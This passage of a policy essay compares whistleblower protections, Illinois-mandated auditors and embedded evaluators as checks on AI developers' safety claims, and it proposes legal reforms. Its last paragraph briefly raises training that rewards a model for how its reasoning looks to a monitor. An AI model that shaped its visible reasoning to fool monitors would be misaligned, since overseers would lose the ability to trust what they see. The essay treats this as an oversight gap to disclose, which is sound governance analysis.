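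Auditors must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and their pay can't depend on the result. They can see unredacted versions of the published documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. But the developer chooses the auditors and can forbid them to copy documents or take notes. The developer also redacts the report before publishing it, and the state receives the redacted copy. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

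Embedded evaluators work inside a company by agreement and can examine safety itself. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that Anthropic had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

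Both arrangements are voluntary. In late September, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but President Trump called its commitments only "morally binding", as Koch and his co-authors report. A company could probably end its agreement with an evaluator without breaking any law.

| | Protected employees in California | Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Embedded evaluators |
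|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Whatever they learn at work, including informal decisions | Records needed to check compliance | Whatever the agreement covers |
| Who can limit publication | State officials, because employees have no protection for going public | The developer, through redactions | The developer, through redactions and, at OpenAI, requests for delay |
| False statement | Yes | Yes, if the records contradict it | Yes, within the agreed scope |
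| Broken commitment | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they compare practice with the framework |
| Missing required item | Yes | Yes | Possibly, though it isn't their main task |
| Vague commitment loosely met | They may see it but usually can't report a violation | Unlikely, because it may count as compliance | Yes, and they can criticise it publicly |
| Method never mentioned | They may see it but have protection only if the danger is catastrophic | Usually outside the audit | Yes, if they have access to the relevant team |

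Embedded evaluators are the most promising check on methods that a company never mentions, while auditors are well suited to checking promises that have dates and records. Employees can see all five kinds of gap, but the law protects them best when they report the kinds that an auditor could also find.

### Using the three checks together

An auditor can miss evidence that nobody shows it. If a team hands over the logs of seven test runs but not the three it discarded, the audit may confirm a false result. An employee who knew about the other three could direct the auditor to them.

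Lawmakers could add auditors and evaluators to the list of people to whom employees can make protected disclosures. These specialists would understand the logs faster than most officials, and their confidentiality agreements would keep trade secrets from spreading. The rule could cover only those to whom the developer has already given access, so that it would not protect disclosures to an outside friend with relevant expertise.

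Illinois may already allow some of this. The new sentence in its Whistleblower Act names no recipient, so it could cover a report of a violation to an auditor. An older clause protects disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that contracts with the employer, if that supervisor tells the employer. But the Act defines a supervisor as someone with authority over the employee or with managerial authority to correct the violation, and an evaluator's manager may have neither kind of authority.

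Such a rule might not have saved Tomek Korbak's job at OpenAI, because he describes his contact with METR only as cooperation with its inquiry. To cover ordinary cooperation, lawmakers would have to forbid retaliation against employees who give an evaluator truthful information within the scope of its agreement with the company. Companies would reasonably want that scope in writing, which would also let employees check it before they spoke.

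Routine audits could also help conceal a whistleblower's identity. If an auditor requests complete test logs from every developer each year, another request would not reveal that an employee had reported a problem. The employee would need a private way to reach the auditor, and the auditor would have to request more than the suspicious files.

All three checks would find more if companies had to make their filings more precise, for example by promising that an outside laboratory will finish its biological weapons test at least ten days before release. AEI objects that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, which has some merit if legislators choose the tests. Legislators could instead let each developer choose its own tests, but require it to state its danger thresholds in measurable terms and list every test it ran, how many runs it excluded, and why.

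Developers might respond by promising fewer tests. If they had to list their tests, anyone could spot this by comparing companies. SB 315 already requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that claims about models are easier to verify. If lawmakers also required developers to disclose any training that rewards a model for how its reasoning looks to a monitor, an engineer who saw the company leave this out could report the omission without having to prove a risk of more than 50 deaths.
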